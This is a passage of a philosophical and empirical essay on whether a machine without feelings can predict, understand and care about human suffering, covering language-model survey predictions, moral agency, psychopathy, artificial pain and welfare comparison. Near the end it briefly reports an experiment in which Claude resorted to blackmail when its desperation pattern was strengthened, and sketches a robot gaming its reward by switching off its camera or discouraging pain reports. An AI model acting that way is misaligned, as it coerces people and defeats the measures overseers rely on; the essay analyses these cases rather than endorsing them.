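Even when compression isn't an error in individual predictions, it causes errors when those predictions are used to count people. Suppose a government wants to know how many people would answer below 4, to budget for helping them, and that answers follow a normal curve with an average of 7. About 8% would be below 4 if the standard deviation were 2.17, as among real people, but only about 0.04% if it were 0.90, as in Claude's predictions. In a city of 100,000 people, a government relying on Claude's predictions would plan for about 40 very dissatisfied people instead of more than 8,000.

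Real answers don't follow a normal curve, which would put another 8% of people above 10, where the scale ends. But the example shows that a narrower spread leaves far fewer people at the extremes. If the profiles explained a quarter of the variance, a perfect guesser's predictions would have a standard deviation of about 1.08, and only about 0.3% of them would fall below 4. In Powdthavee's study, the models broadly identified the income groups in which very low satisfaction was most common, but they often got its frequency wrong. They could help someone decide where to send interviewers, but they couldn't reliably predict how many people the interviewers would find in distress.

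The wording of Powdthavee's instruction may have made this worse. In the eight-person example, the most likely answer is 7 for the first group and 9 for the second. A model that correctly gave each person's most likely answer would miss both people who are worse off than the rest and predict an average of 8 instead of 7.

The solution is to ask the model for the probability of each answer instead of a single number. For each of the first four people, the correct prediction is a 25% chance of a 3 and a 75% chance of a 7. Added over the four people, these probabilities give one 3 and three 7s, which matches their answers. The model still can't identify which of the four is unhappy, but the government would budget for the right number of unhappy people.

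Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four language models respond to World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, immigration and corruption, either with single answers or with probabilities. They measured the gap between the models' distribution of answers and people's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). When the models gave single answers, the gap was between 0.23 and 0.38. When they gave probabilities, it fell to between 0.04 and 0.05 for three of the four models. The fourth, a small version of Llama, rarely produced usable probabilities.

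Asking models for probabilities did little to improve their predictions about individuals. On the same questions, the answer a model rated most probable matched the person's real answer at most 28% of the time. Predicting the most common answer among people of the same country, age group, sex and so on was correct about 39% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also found that models exaggerate how much people's opinions depend on the groups they belong to. In the United States, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in models' answers. Some exaggeration is expected when a model makes the same guess for everyone with the same profile. In the eight-person example, the profile explains a quarter of the variation in people's answers but all of the variation in the guesses. But the exaggeration also appeared when the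 models gave probabilities, which suggests that they do stereotype people.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A government using a model with the same bias might conclude that almost every unemployed man in a district is miserable and almost nobody with a job is. If it distributed aid on that basis, some would go to unemployed men who are coping well, and none would go to a lonely woman who works full time.

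### Why regression did better

In the first study, regression predicted people's satisfaction better than any of the four language models. Regression has no feelings, so the models' larger errors don't show that a predictor must have lived a good or bad life to predict accurately whether someone's life is going well.

Regression also had an advantage unrelated to feeling. The researchers fitted it to about 51,000 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, while the language models were given none of those answers. They had to estimate people's reported satisfaction from their characteristics, using patterns learned from general text. With tens of thousands of real answers, anyone could find that education matters less to life satisfaction than people's writing tends to suggest.

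A fairer comparison would train the language models on the same answers. Training on people's ratings removed much of GPT-4o-mini's error in rating how strongly words relate to the senses and movement. Similar training might remove much of the error in predicting life satisfaction too, but neither life-satisfaction study tried it. The answers would still have to come from people who have feelings, as the word ratings did.

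Neither study asked people to make the same predictions as the models, so there is no direct evidence of how much experience would help. Someone who has been out of work might judge more accurately than GPT how an unemployed stranger in Zimbabwe feels about his life, but she might also assume that unemployment means to him what it meant to her.

Judging by Oparina and colleagues' estimates, even the best statistical methods miss about half of what could be predicted about life satisfaction. Giving a language model more facts about a person doesn't necessarily make its predictions much more accurate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that had detailed personal information about the people they were imitating. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those people's actual answers, and were only modestly more accurate than the answers the same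 models gave without that information.

Some of what is missing is information the survey never collected. A World Values Survey profile can show that a woman is widowed, but not whether her husband died last month or twenty years ago. A reader who had lost her own husband would know how much that difference matters, but she couldn't tell from the profile when the death happened.

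## Whether one must have suffered to know that suffering is bad, and to care

Someone could correctly predict every widow's survey answer and not care that some of them were miserable. People who doubt that a learner without feelings could understand suffering often have more than accuracy in mind. They may mean that only someone who has suffered can know that suffering is bad, or that only someone who has suffered would be moved to relieve it. Some philosophers go further and hold that only a being with feelings can do anything for a moral reason. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a program might know that Mrs. L's pain is bad and do nothing about it, or it might reliably relieve her pain without having what these philosophers would accept as a moral reason.

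### What a first pain teaches

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, adapts the Mary argument from facts to values. The target is internalism, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a desire or other motive she already has. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who has never felt pain could know all the physical facts about it, know her own desires, and reason perfectly about how to satisfy them.
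2. When she first feels pain, she learns something new about value, namely that this is bad and that there is reason to stop it.
3. Internalists can't explain how she learns this, because on their view she could already have worked out her reasons from her motives.
4. So internalism is false.

Kahane thinks that other theories on which value depends on people's attitudes face a similar difficulty.

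An internalist could reply that the pain gives her a new desire for it to stop, and that this desire gives her a new reason. She would then have learned something about herself, much as she might discover that she likes olives. Kahane's argument is stronger if she also learns that she had a reason to avoid pain all along, and that the burns patients she had read about were in a bad state. As with Jackson's Mary, the problem for the theory would be what she hadn't known about other people.

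Even if Kahane is right, there may be ways to learn that pain is bad without feeling it. Before her first burn, the woman could have heard it from anyone who had been burned. She would then know it on the word of people able to judge, much as most of us know that a difficult theorem is true, and the burn would later let her see it for herself.

Knowing from experience that suffering is bad doesn't prevent serious mistakes about it. The doctors who operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia had presumably all felt pain themselves, but many wrongly believed that newborns couldn't feel it.

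### Feeling someone else's aversion

Knowing that something is bad is not the same as caring about it. But Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, argues that one kind of knowledge of suffering would make indifference impossible. The knowledge in question is what Russell called knowledge by acquaintance. Applied to a nurse and Mrs. L, the argument is:

1. When Mrs. L suffers, she is directly aware of a pain and of her felt aversion to it.
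2. Nothing in how the pain or the aversion feels marks it as belonging to her in particular.
3. So if the nurse were directly aware of both, she would feel the aversion as her own.
4. She would then want Mrs. L's pain to stop.
5. So if she is indifferent, she must lack this knowledge of Mrs. L's suffering.

Atiq supports the second step by quoting David Hume, who reported that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or pain, and never a self. Atiq also asks us to imagine two people who share part of a brain and have one headache between them, without either knowing about the other. If the experience of a headache included whose headache it was, this should be hard to imagine.

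The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana come close to being a real case. Their brains are linked by a band of tissue between their thalami, structures that relay sensation. When one is hurt, both cry. But after a fall while sledging, Krista said that she had felt her sister's pain and that it hadn't hurt her. Atiq thinks it more likely that the link carried only part of the feeling than that Krista was fully aware of the pain and didn't mind it. Neither possibility would refute the argument, because Atiq makes no claim about someone who shares a pain but not the aversion to it.

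Atiq defines suffering to include aversion to the pain, so a nurse who shared Mrs. L's suffering would, by definition, want the pain to stop. The argument therefore relies heavily on its first step. Atiq accepts that the nurse might still not act on this desire, because she might have stronger ones or fail to do what is needed to satisfy it.

Atiq also concedes that probably nobody has ever been directly acquainted with another person's suffering, and that such acquaintance may be impossible. The kind nurse therefore lacks this knowledge as much as the callous one. Atiq answers that empathy approximates it. The kind nurse sees Mrs. L wince and becomes distressed. She is acquainted only with her own distress, but it is unpleasant like Mrs. L's pain, and it can seem to her that she is feeling that pain. If she then helps instead of looking away, Atiq credits her with intellectual courage, because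 she would rather bear something unpleasant than stop being aware of it. Walking off or taking an "anti-empathy pill" would be a failing like wishful thinking.

This concession narrows the gap between people and machines. People have no direct contact with another's suffering, so that can't be what makes them care, and a machine that lacks it is not missing something people have. The nurse has a stand-in for Mrs. L's pain, and so does a program that estimates the pain from her notes.

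The nurse's stand-in distress hurts, which gives her a motive to do something. But leaving the room might end that distress just as effectively as fetching a painkiller. Atiq needs a further motive to explain why she stays, such as a love of knowledge. He allows that people may instead stay out of care and respect for the sufferer. If the nurse already cares about Mrs. L, it is unclear how much her own distress adds to her motive to help.

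### What sharing pain adds

Atiq and Duncan, in *I Feel Your Pain*, make a more modest case for sharing pain. They distinguish four things that "I feel your pain" could mean. Two people might have the same pain, or share part of it, which would take something like the twins' joined brains. They might have separate pains that feel exactly alike, but this is impossible in practice because each person's memories, beliefs and body affect how a pain feels. Or they might have separate pains that feel partly alike, as two friends do after getting sunburnt on the same beach, and this is the only kind of sharing that is part of ordinary life.

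Atiq and Duncan argue that sharing another person's pain, even partially, gives knowledge that can't be gained any other way. While a person is in pain, she can know many details of how it feels and how it changes her outlook. She can't put all of this into words or remember it all, so she loses much of it soon after the pain stops. Someone who is not in pain now therefore lacks some of this knowledge, even if she has felt pain before, and can regain it only by feeling pain again.

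Most of the experimental evidence they cite for this rapid loss is about vision, where some of what we see stays in memory for only a couple of hundred milliseconds. They also mention that tasting an exotic fruit after a long gap can remind us of something we had forgotten. The fading that Ruttan and colleagues suspected in people's memories of unemployment may be a similar loss.

The nurse knows her own pain in detail, but this tells her about Mrs. L's pain only as far as the two are alike. People who had been through something similar to a speaker's experience were no better at judging her feelings than people who had not, so the likeness may often be too slight to help.

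The argument also puts most carers, most of the time, in the same position as people who have never suffered. A nurse who once broke her hip but feels fine today also lacks the fleeting knowledge, yet few people would say she doesn't know that Mrs. L's pain is bad. Atiq and Duncan grant that a person can know that someone else's pain is bad, and understand why the sufferer minds it, without being in pain at the time. But the person in their example has felt similar pain before, so they have not granted this to someone who has never felt such pain.

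They also claim that the nurse acts better if she shares the pain. Helping based on what she read in a chart would still be commendable, but they doubt she would be acting for all the right reasons, because she would lack a rich understanding of why the pain should stop.

Sharing pain may matter to the sufferer as well. The philosopher Olivia Bailey, whom Atiq and Duncan discuss, argues that people have a deep need for "humane understanding", which requires another person to share their emotions. If Mrs. L wants her daughter to share some of her pain, a program without feelings can't do that for her, however well it predicts the pain. That is a good reason to have people at her bedside, but it doesn't suggest that the program would be wrong about which medicine to give her.

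### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a being without feelings can't act for moral reasons. A moral zombie would behave exactly as people do, sometimes giving to charity and sometimes betraying its friends, but it would feel nothing. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail and feel nothing. Their large effects on people's lives don't make them moral agents, since hurricanes have large effects too.

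Véliz argues that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. To act for a moral reason, it must care about the reason and understand what is at stake, and she holds that only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can do either. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving.

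According to Véliz, an agent needs only some experience of pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of pain, so someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. This experience gives people an "internal moral lab", in which they imagine what an action would do to someone and flinch or smile at the thought. For an algorithm without feelings, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps ranked by number, and such lists fail in cases their makers did not foresee. For example, a program designed to avoid making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children.

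In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a robot that has every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. The robot would have a third-person concept of pain. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to meet them. People already use a third-person concept when they think about someone else's pain.

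Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's test of moral understanding. By this test, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about similar acts. These abilities don't seem to require feeling anything.

As for caring, Semler points out that people have many desires that don't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard, for example, without feeling the desire. A robot could want others to be well off without feeling that desire either. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

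Véliz could reply that Thea wants the marker only because of something she has feelings about, such as teaching well. Semler doubts that Thea's desire to share what she knows has to feel like anything either. Examples like this can't settle whether unfelt desires depend on felt ones, because everyone who has the first kind also has the second.

Semler's other examples have the same limitation. Having been sad doesn't enable Mel to understand depression, and a depressed person could fairly object if Mel claimed it did. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler concludes that this understanding doesn't come from people's own experience. But Véliz could say that people know what it would mean for an octopus to suffer only because they know what it is for their own feelings to be bad.

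We can't settle the question by looking at people born unable to feel bodily pain, because they have presumably felt grief or fear. Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. But Semler thinks the other side must explain why a little experience of pain should make the difference between understanding morality and not.

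Véliz and Semler agree that feelings often help people to notice harm and respond to it. Semler thinks that understanding that pain is bad only involves being able to explain why and act accordingly in new situations, while Véliz thinks it involves something more. If Semler is right, researchers could in principle test whether a machine understands, but on Véliz's view a machine could pass every such test and still not understand.

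The vaccination example illustrates a different claim, that a machine without feelings would eventually fail a test. Today's language models have read a great deal about vaccinating children, so they are unlikely to fail that one. The failures would have to come in situations that people have rarely written about, and researchers could test for them there.

Véliz also wrote that people cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. This no longer describes behaviour well, since people now often change a language model's answer by pointing out something it overlooked. Whether the model then has a reason, in Véliz's sense, is still in dispute.

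Véliz also has a practical worry that if people call an algorithm a moral agent, they may blame it for harm and excuse those who designed or deployed it. Semler's argument doesn't remove that worry, because it is about what someone could build in principle, and Semler expects real artificial moral agents to be a long way off. Until then, a program could serve Mrs. L well without being a moral agent, as a thermometer does, as long as a person is responsible for how the staff use it.

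### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of guilt. In the popular picture, people with psychopathy know exactly what their victims feel and don't care. If that is right, they are a counterexample to the idea that knowing about suffering makes people want to relieve it.

The evidence supports part of this account. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* cites a combined analysis of earlier studies in which people with psychopathic traits processed other people's distress normally when explicitly told to. They may be less likely to do so unprompted. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes an experiment in which Meffert and colleagues scanned adults with psychopathy while they watched clips of a hand being hurt and while they underwent the same treatment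 themselves. When they simply watched, their brain activity overlapped less with their response to their own pain than it did in other people. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, the overlap was similar to other people's.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) found a less encouraging result in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They scanned 121 men in prison, 37 of whom scored high on a standard checklist for psychopathy. Those 37 men's brains responded typically when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined someone else in pain. So asking such men to take another person's perspective may not be enough to produce the usual response.

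Neither experiment directly shows what the participants knew or whether they cared. Danziger's patients showed that overlapping brain activity doesn't prove that an observer shares someone else's pain.

Psychopathy also combines several traits, and *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* links poor empathy mainly to one of them, callousness. Some people with psychopathic traits may feel less pain themselves. *Pain Processing in a Social Context* cites a study that found a higher pain threshold in people with psychopathic tendencies, and Véliz suggests that insensitivity to their own pain may contribute to their insensitivity to other people's. If so, these people are not a clear example of knowing suffering as well as anyone and still being indifferent to it.

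But people with a high pain threshold can still feel pain. People with psychopathy have felt pain, and many show little concern for anyone else's, so having felt it does not guarantee concern. This doesn't refute Atiq, who can say that they lack acquaintance with their victims' suffering, as everyone does. It is also consistent with Véliz's view that feeling is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Semler suggests that people with psychopathy may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem is a wider difficulty with governing themselves rationally.

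Philosophers have also compared psychopathy with autism to work out which part of empathy matters for morality. Jeanette Kennett argued that empathy isn't necessary, because autistic people lack it but still make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola replied that autistic people do share others' feelings but have trouble identifying them, while people with psychopathy can identify feelings but have trouble sharing them. Aaltola concluded that sharing feelings is what matters. These are broad generalisations about two varied groups, and Semler objects that people with psychopathy differ from others in more than empathy. A better test would be a being that can work out what others feel, shares none of it and otherwise reasons well, and a language model that feels nothing may come closest.

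### Pain that people don't mind

Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, quotes a 1948 medical report on ten dying patients who had lobotomies, operations on the front of the brain, because their pain was otherwise untreatable. Afterwards, all ten said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* mentions many published cases of patients who, for various reasons, report pain without finding it unpleasant. Patients with pain asymbolia are among the best known.

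Some researchers deny that an experience nobody minds can be pain. The anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher found that many soldiers badly wounded at Anzio in the Second World War said they had no pain from their wounds, or too little to want medication. Yet they complained as loudly as anyone when someone was clumsy with a needle. Some scientists thought the soldiers had pain but didn't react to it. Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey found this idea of "nonpainful pain" absurd, and thought it more reasonable to say the soldiers felt no pain from their wounds.

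Goldstick agrees that we don't normally call a sensation pain unless the person wants it to stop, but thinks the word is loose enough to have several related senses. The lobotomy patients' case is harder to explain away than the soldiers', because the patients said the pain was still there.

If the woman in Kahane's argument had a first pain like theirs, she would learn what the sensation is like but not that it is bad. It therefore seems that people learn that suffering is bad from its unpleasantness, so someone who has never felt bodily pain could learn this from seasickness or grief.

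In *Pain, dislike and experience* (2009), Kahane considers whether such cases show that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane argues that even if people could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, and it would then not be bad in itself, pain could still be bad because of how it feels. Pain might have to be disliked to be bad without the dislike being the reason it is bad, just as a match needs oxygen to light but lights because it is struck.

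Giving a machine pain might not make it care. Even if a robot could feel a sensation whenever something damaged it, it might be as indifferent to that sensation as these lobotomy patients were to theirs.

### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers have proposed making machines vulnerable so that they will care about others. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggest building robots from soft, easily damaged materials and giving them the task of keeping their internal conditions within safe limits. Living bodies do this when they regulate temperature or blood sugar, and Man and Damasio think feelings reflect how well this regulation is going. A robot built this way might develop an equivalent of feeling. If its feelings also depended on how others were doing, it would have a motive to treat them well.

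In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, Minoru Asada (2019) proposes giving robots a pain system, from which they might develop empathy and eventually morality. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) warn that machines that can read feelings but don't share them could behave like sociopaths. Like Asada, they want artificial agents to be vulnerable, and to learn to connect other beings' states with their own.

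Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man later tested a simple version of the idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Their simulated agents learned by trial and error to keep their own internal state healthy. The agents learned to help a partner when the partner's distress also made their own state worse, but not when they could merely observe the partner's state.

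We should expect this from agents whose training rewards them only for their own condition, since a partner's starvation doesn't lower their reward. Tying the two conditions together is one way to make the partner's condition affect the agent's reward. But a designer could also reward the agent directly for the partner's condition, without making the agent vulnerable.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a robot tries to keep its own distress low and takes on half of any distress it detects in Mrs. L. Her distress is 8, so the robot's is 4. Fetching a nurse would relieve her completely but require 1 point of effort from the robot.

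| | Robot's distress | Mrs. L's distress |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 8 |
| Fetch a nurse | 1 | 0 |
| Switch off the camera | 0 | 8 |

The robot does best by switching off its camera, which is like taking Atiq's anti-empathy pill. A robot rewarded for lowering Mrs. L's distress would gain nothing by switching off its camera, and it would not need any distress of its own. But someone would have to measure her distress, and if the reward depended on how often she reported pain, the robot could do well by discouraging her from reporting it.

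Developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on people's preferences, which can reward considerate answers. If this training makes a model reliably considerate, concern, or at least behaviour that looks like it, doesn't require artificial pain. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether such behaviour is real concern.

A vulnerable machine's own distress might also compete with its concern for others. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's suggestion that unmanned weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect their judgment. The email-assistant experiment gives this worry some support, because Claude resorted to blackmail more often when researchers strengthened its internal pattern for desperation and suppressed the one for calm. A machine may not need to feel desperate to act as a desperate person would. A care robot that gave great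 weight to avoiding damage to itself might leave Mrs. L behind in a fire.

The most serious objection to the proposals is that they might create real suffering. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because it could cause an enormous amount of new suffering. Artificial pain that is only a signal doesn't supply what Véliz thinks machines lack, and other kinds of training might have the same effect. If the pain is real, every copy of the machine is another being that can suffer. Designers couldn't count on that suffering to make the machine kind, judging by people with psychopathy and the formerly unemployed people in Ruttan's study.

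## How much a given suffering counts

A nurse who knows that pain is bad and wants to relieve it may still have to choose whose pain to relieve first. Suppose Mrs. L and Mr. Dahl, in the next room, both rate their pain 7 out of 10, and the nurse has time for only one of them before lunch. To help whoever is suffering more, she has to make an interpersonal comparison. Their equal ratings are evidence of equal pain only if both patients mean the same thing by 7.

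### What a 7 tells us

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe the problem using a "reporting function", which turns a person's state into the number she gives:

report = f(state)

Each person has their own f. We can at least assume that it is increasing, so that more pain leads to a higher number. Suppose the true strength of pain runs from 0 to 100 on a scale nobody can see. Mrs. L divides the strength by 10, so her 7 stands for 70. Mr. Dahl may do the same, or he may divide by 5 and call anything above 50 a 10, which would make his 7 stand for 35. If he reports 3 on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 7 on Wednesday, his pain may have been 30, 50 and 70, or 15, 25 and 35. Both fit his reports, and another year of reports wouldn't tell us which was right.

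His reports rank his days, with Wednesday worse than Tuesday, but to measure his pain we would also have to know whether the rise from 3 to 5 was as large as the rise from 5 to 7. In this example it was, whichever way he divides, so we could measure his pain on his own scale and still not know how it compares with Mrs. L's.

Having felt pain doesn't solve this problem for the nurse. If she once had a bad hip and rated the pain a 7, she knows what her own 7 feels like. To learn anything from this about Mr. Dahl's 7, she has to assume that he uses the numbers as she does, and she has to assume the same about the person she is comparing him with.

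### Whether people use the numbers alike

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested whether the steps on a life satisfaction scale are equal. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, so that the gaps matched what they had meant when they rated their own lives. The researchers scored each person from 0 (all gaps equal) to 1 (a single gap takes up the whole line). The 883 people who passed the checks averaged 0.17. On a line 100 units long, equal gaps would be 10 units each, and a score of 0.17 means the gaps typically differ from that by about 5 units.

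The points on the satisfaction scale are fairly evenly spaced, but any unevenness affects some conclusions more than others. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced over 28,000 published estimates of how various factors relate to wellbeing. For about a quarter of them, some plausible spacing of the points would reverse the direction of the effect. The estimates for income and unemployment mostly kept their direction, but the income needed to make up for unemployment varied a great deal with the spacing. Satisfaction reports are therefore better evidence that something makes life worse than of how much worse it makes life compared with something else. Weighing one person's trouble against another's requires that comparison.

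Two people could each treat the steps on a scale as equal and still mean different things by 7. To test for this, Benjamin and colleagues had 3,358 Americans use a scale from 0 to 100 to rate things that were the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a grey circle. People who rated these images higher also tended to rate their own lives higher, though the correlation was only 0.12. About three fifths of the differences in how people used the scale carried over from one kind of question to another. After the researchers adjusted for these differences and for random errors in answering, the variance in wellbeing fell by more than half. Some of the spread in life satisfaction ratings that language models fail to reproduce may therefore not reflect differences in welfare.

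Similar corrections can change how countries rank. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* describes a study of ten European countries in which Denmark fell from first to fifth in life satisfaction once researchers allowed for differences in how people used the scale.

Pain ratings are harder to correct this way. The circles work because we can assume that the same circle looks about equally dark to everybody. The same heat may hurt one person more than another, and we are trying to find out whether it does. Researchers could instead have everyone rate the pain of an imaginary patient. But Benjamin and colleagues cite the economist Angus Deaton's objection that people whose own situation is very different may be unable to imagine the one described. If so, people would be rating different things.

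### Judges who have known both

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that the only way to find out which of two pains is sharper is by "the general suffrage of those who are familiar with both". On this view, a woman who has passed a kidney stone and given birth can judge which hurts more, but a doctor who has experienced neither can't, and a program that feels nothing can't either.

Mill would decide which of two pains is worse by the vote of people who have felt both, and a learner who has felt neither can still count the votes. Suppose 200 women have been through both childbirth and a kidney stone, and 150 of them say that the stone was worse. A program that has processed all 200 accounts has the full result, while a woman who has been through both but hasn't asked anyone else knows only her own vote. Mill thought there was no higher authority than the vote, so the program would not be missing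 any better evidence.

The program could not judge a comparison without votes on it. If only three people have ever had a certain pair of conditions, there are few votes to count, and nobody recovers from advanced dementia to compare it with anything. A person with relevant experience could at least try to imagine the missing comparison. Votes also could not settle whether Mrs. L's hip hurts her more than Mr. Dahl's back hurts him, because nobody has felt both.

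### Imagining being each of them

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves as each person in turn. Under his proposal, the nurse would compare being in Mrs. L's situation, with Mrs. L's tastes and upbringing, with being in Mr. Dahl's situation, with Mr. Dahl's tastes and upbringing. If the nurse loves quiet but Mr. Dahl loves company, she should not assume that his noisy room makes his life worse.

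Harsanyi thought that different people would agree about such comparisons if they knew enough. People's tastes and reactions have causes, such as their genes and childhoods, and he assumed that two people who were alike in all these respects would feel the same way in the same situation. Someone who understood the causes could allow for them. He accepted that no observation could prove this assumption, because nobody can directly compare two people's feelings.

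The philosopher John Broome objected that knowing what causes people's preferences doesn't make us share them. Suppose the nurse and a hermit both understand exactly how a large family made her sociable and how years alone made him solitary. They could still disagree about whether it is better to be a sociable person with friends or a solitary person with none, because each would judge by preferences their own life had produced. If Broome is right, Harsanyi's method may give a different answer for each person who uses it.

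Harsanyi's method also relies on imagining another person's situation, and experiments by Eyal and colleagues suggest that trying harder to do this doesn't make people more accurate. A learner without feelings can more easily use the method's underlying assumption, that people with similar bodies and histories feel similar things. A program can apply this assumption to Mrs. L and Mr. Dahl as well as the nurse can, but it can't count itself among the similar people, as she does when she reasons from her own bad hip to theirs.

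### Trading years for health

Health economists avoid rating scales by asking people what they would give up. In a time trade-off, someone might choose between living ten years with a condition and living fewer years in full health. If she finds ten years with arthritis exactly as good as seven in full health, the value of a year with arthritis is

7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

where a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0. The calculation assumes that each year matters equally to her, so that she doesn't care much more about next year than about the tenth.

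This measures a condition more directly than a rating does. A year is the same length for everyone, and it doesn't matter what the person means by 7 out of 10. But the unit is her own year of full health, and people may get different amounts of welfare from such a year. Suppose we could see that a healthy year is worth 50 units of welfare to Mrs. L and 200 to Mr. Dahl.

| | Mrs. L | Mr. Dahl |
|---|---|---|
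| Healthy years as good as ten with the condition | 7 | 9 |
| Value from the trade-off | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Welfare in a healthy year | 50 | 200 |
| Welfare in a year with the condition | 35 | 180 |
| Welfare lost each year | 15 | 20 |

Mrs. L's condition is three times as bad as Mr. Dahl's when measured by their trade-offs, but he loses more welfare. Nothing either of them could say about trading years would reveal this. Economists compare the two by assuming that a year of full health counts the same for everyone. That may be a fair way for a health service to treat people equally, but it isn't based on evidence about what they feel.

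A health service that uses official values for states of health already relies largely on judges who would fail Mill's test, because most of the people who set those values are imagining the conditions. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults chosen to represent the British public, and each valued ten states of health. The worst state, with extreme problems in every area the questionnaire covers, was valued at −0.567. A negative value means that people would rather be dead than live in that state, and a year of it would cancel out more than half a year of full health.

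### Why patients and the public disagree

People with a serious illness or disability often say that their lives are better than outsiders expect, which researchers call the disability paradox. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies in which patients and other people valued states of health. In time trade-offs, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be rid of a condition, patients' values were 0.05 higher on average. The difference was only 0.02 when both groups valued a written description, but 0.24 when patients valued their own health. A difference of 0.24 means that patients would give up about two and a half fewer years out of ten than other people would. That figure comes from only three comparisons, and Peeters warns against drawing practical conclusions from it. An earlier analysis by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), *A meta-analysis demonstrates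 no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no reliable gap.

A gap of 0.24 would matter a great deal. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.70 and patients at 0.94. The table shows how many years of full health each treatment would be worth.

| | Using the public's value | Using patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Curing someone who has ten years to live | 3.0 | 0.6 |
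| Giving ten more years to someone who can't be cured | 7.0 | 9.4 |

Using the public's value for the condition instead of patients' makes a cure look five times as useful, but it also makes keeping a person with the condition alive look less worthwhile.

One explanation is that patients know something the public doesn't. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of this debate, cites the example of a person with multiple sclerosis, who may find that small daily frustrations bother her less than before. Few people would think of that when imagining the illness. Outsiders also tend to picture what the illness takes away and overlook what it leaves unchanged.

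Patients may also have adapted. They may have learned new ways of doing things, which makes their lives better. Or they may have lowered their hopes to what they can still achieve, and people disagree about whether that is an improvement. If a man has stopped wanting to walk in the hills because he can't, a desire theory of welfare may count him as no worse off, while an objective list theory could still count the loss.

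The third possibility is that patients' lives haven't improved but their standards have shifted, so that a day they would once have called a 4 is now a 7. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* mentions patients recovering from surgery who reported no improvement in their quality of life. Their ratings alone don't show whether they weren't getting better in ways that mattered to them or their standards had risen as fast as their health.

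Trade-offs should be less vulnerable to shifting standards because they don't use rating words, but they have other weaknesses. A woman who has been ill for thirty years may no longer remember what full health was like, and so offer little to get it back. Peeters suggests that people may also be reluctant to give up the state of health they already have. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the gap between patients' judgments and the general population's comes from the measurement methods.

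Pain may be an exception to the paradox. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, predicted that outsiders would underestimate pain because it has no clear outward sign. They asked 2,656 Americans to value life with either mild or severe chronic pain. People in severe pain valued both lower than people without pain did. Yet in *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, patients with chronic low back pain valued their own health 0.069 higher than the public would. The two results are compatible if people in pain think pain is worse than others realise but the rest of their lives is better.

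People who have lived both with and without a condition can disagree about how bad it is, which weakens the case for favouring patients' valuations over the public's. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Of these, 100 had since had it reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did, and about as low as members of the public who had never had one.

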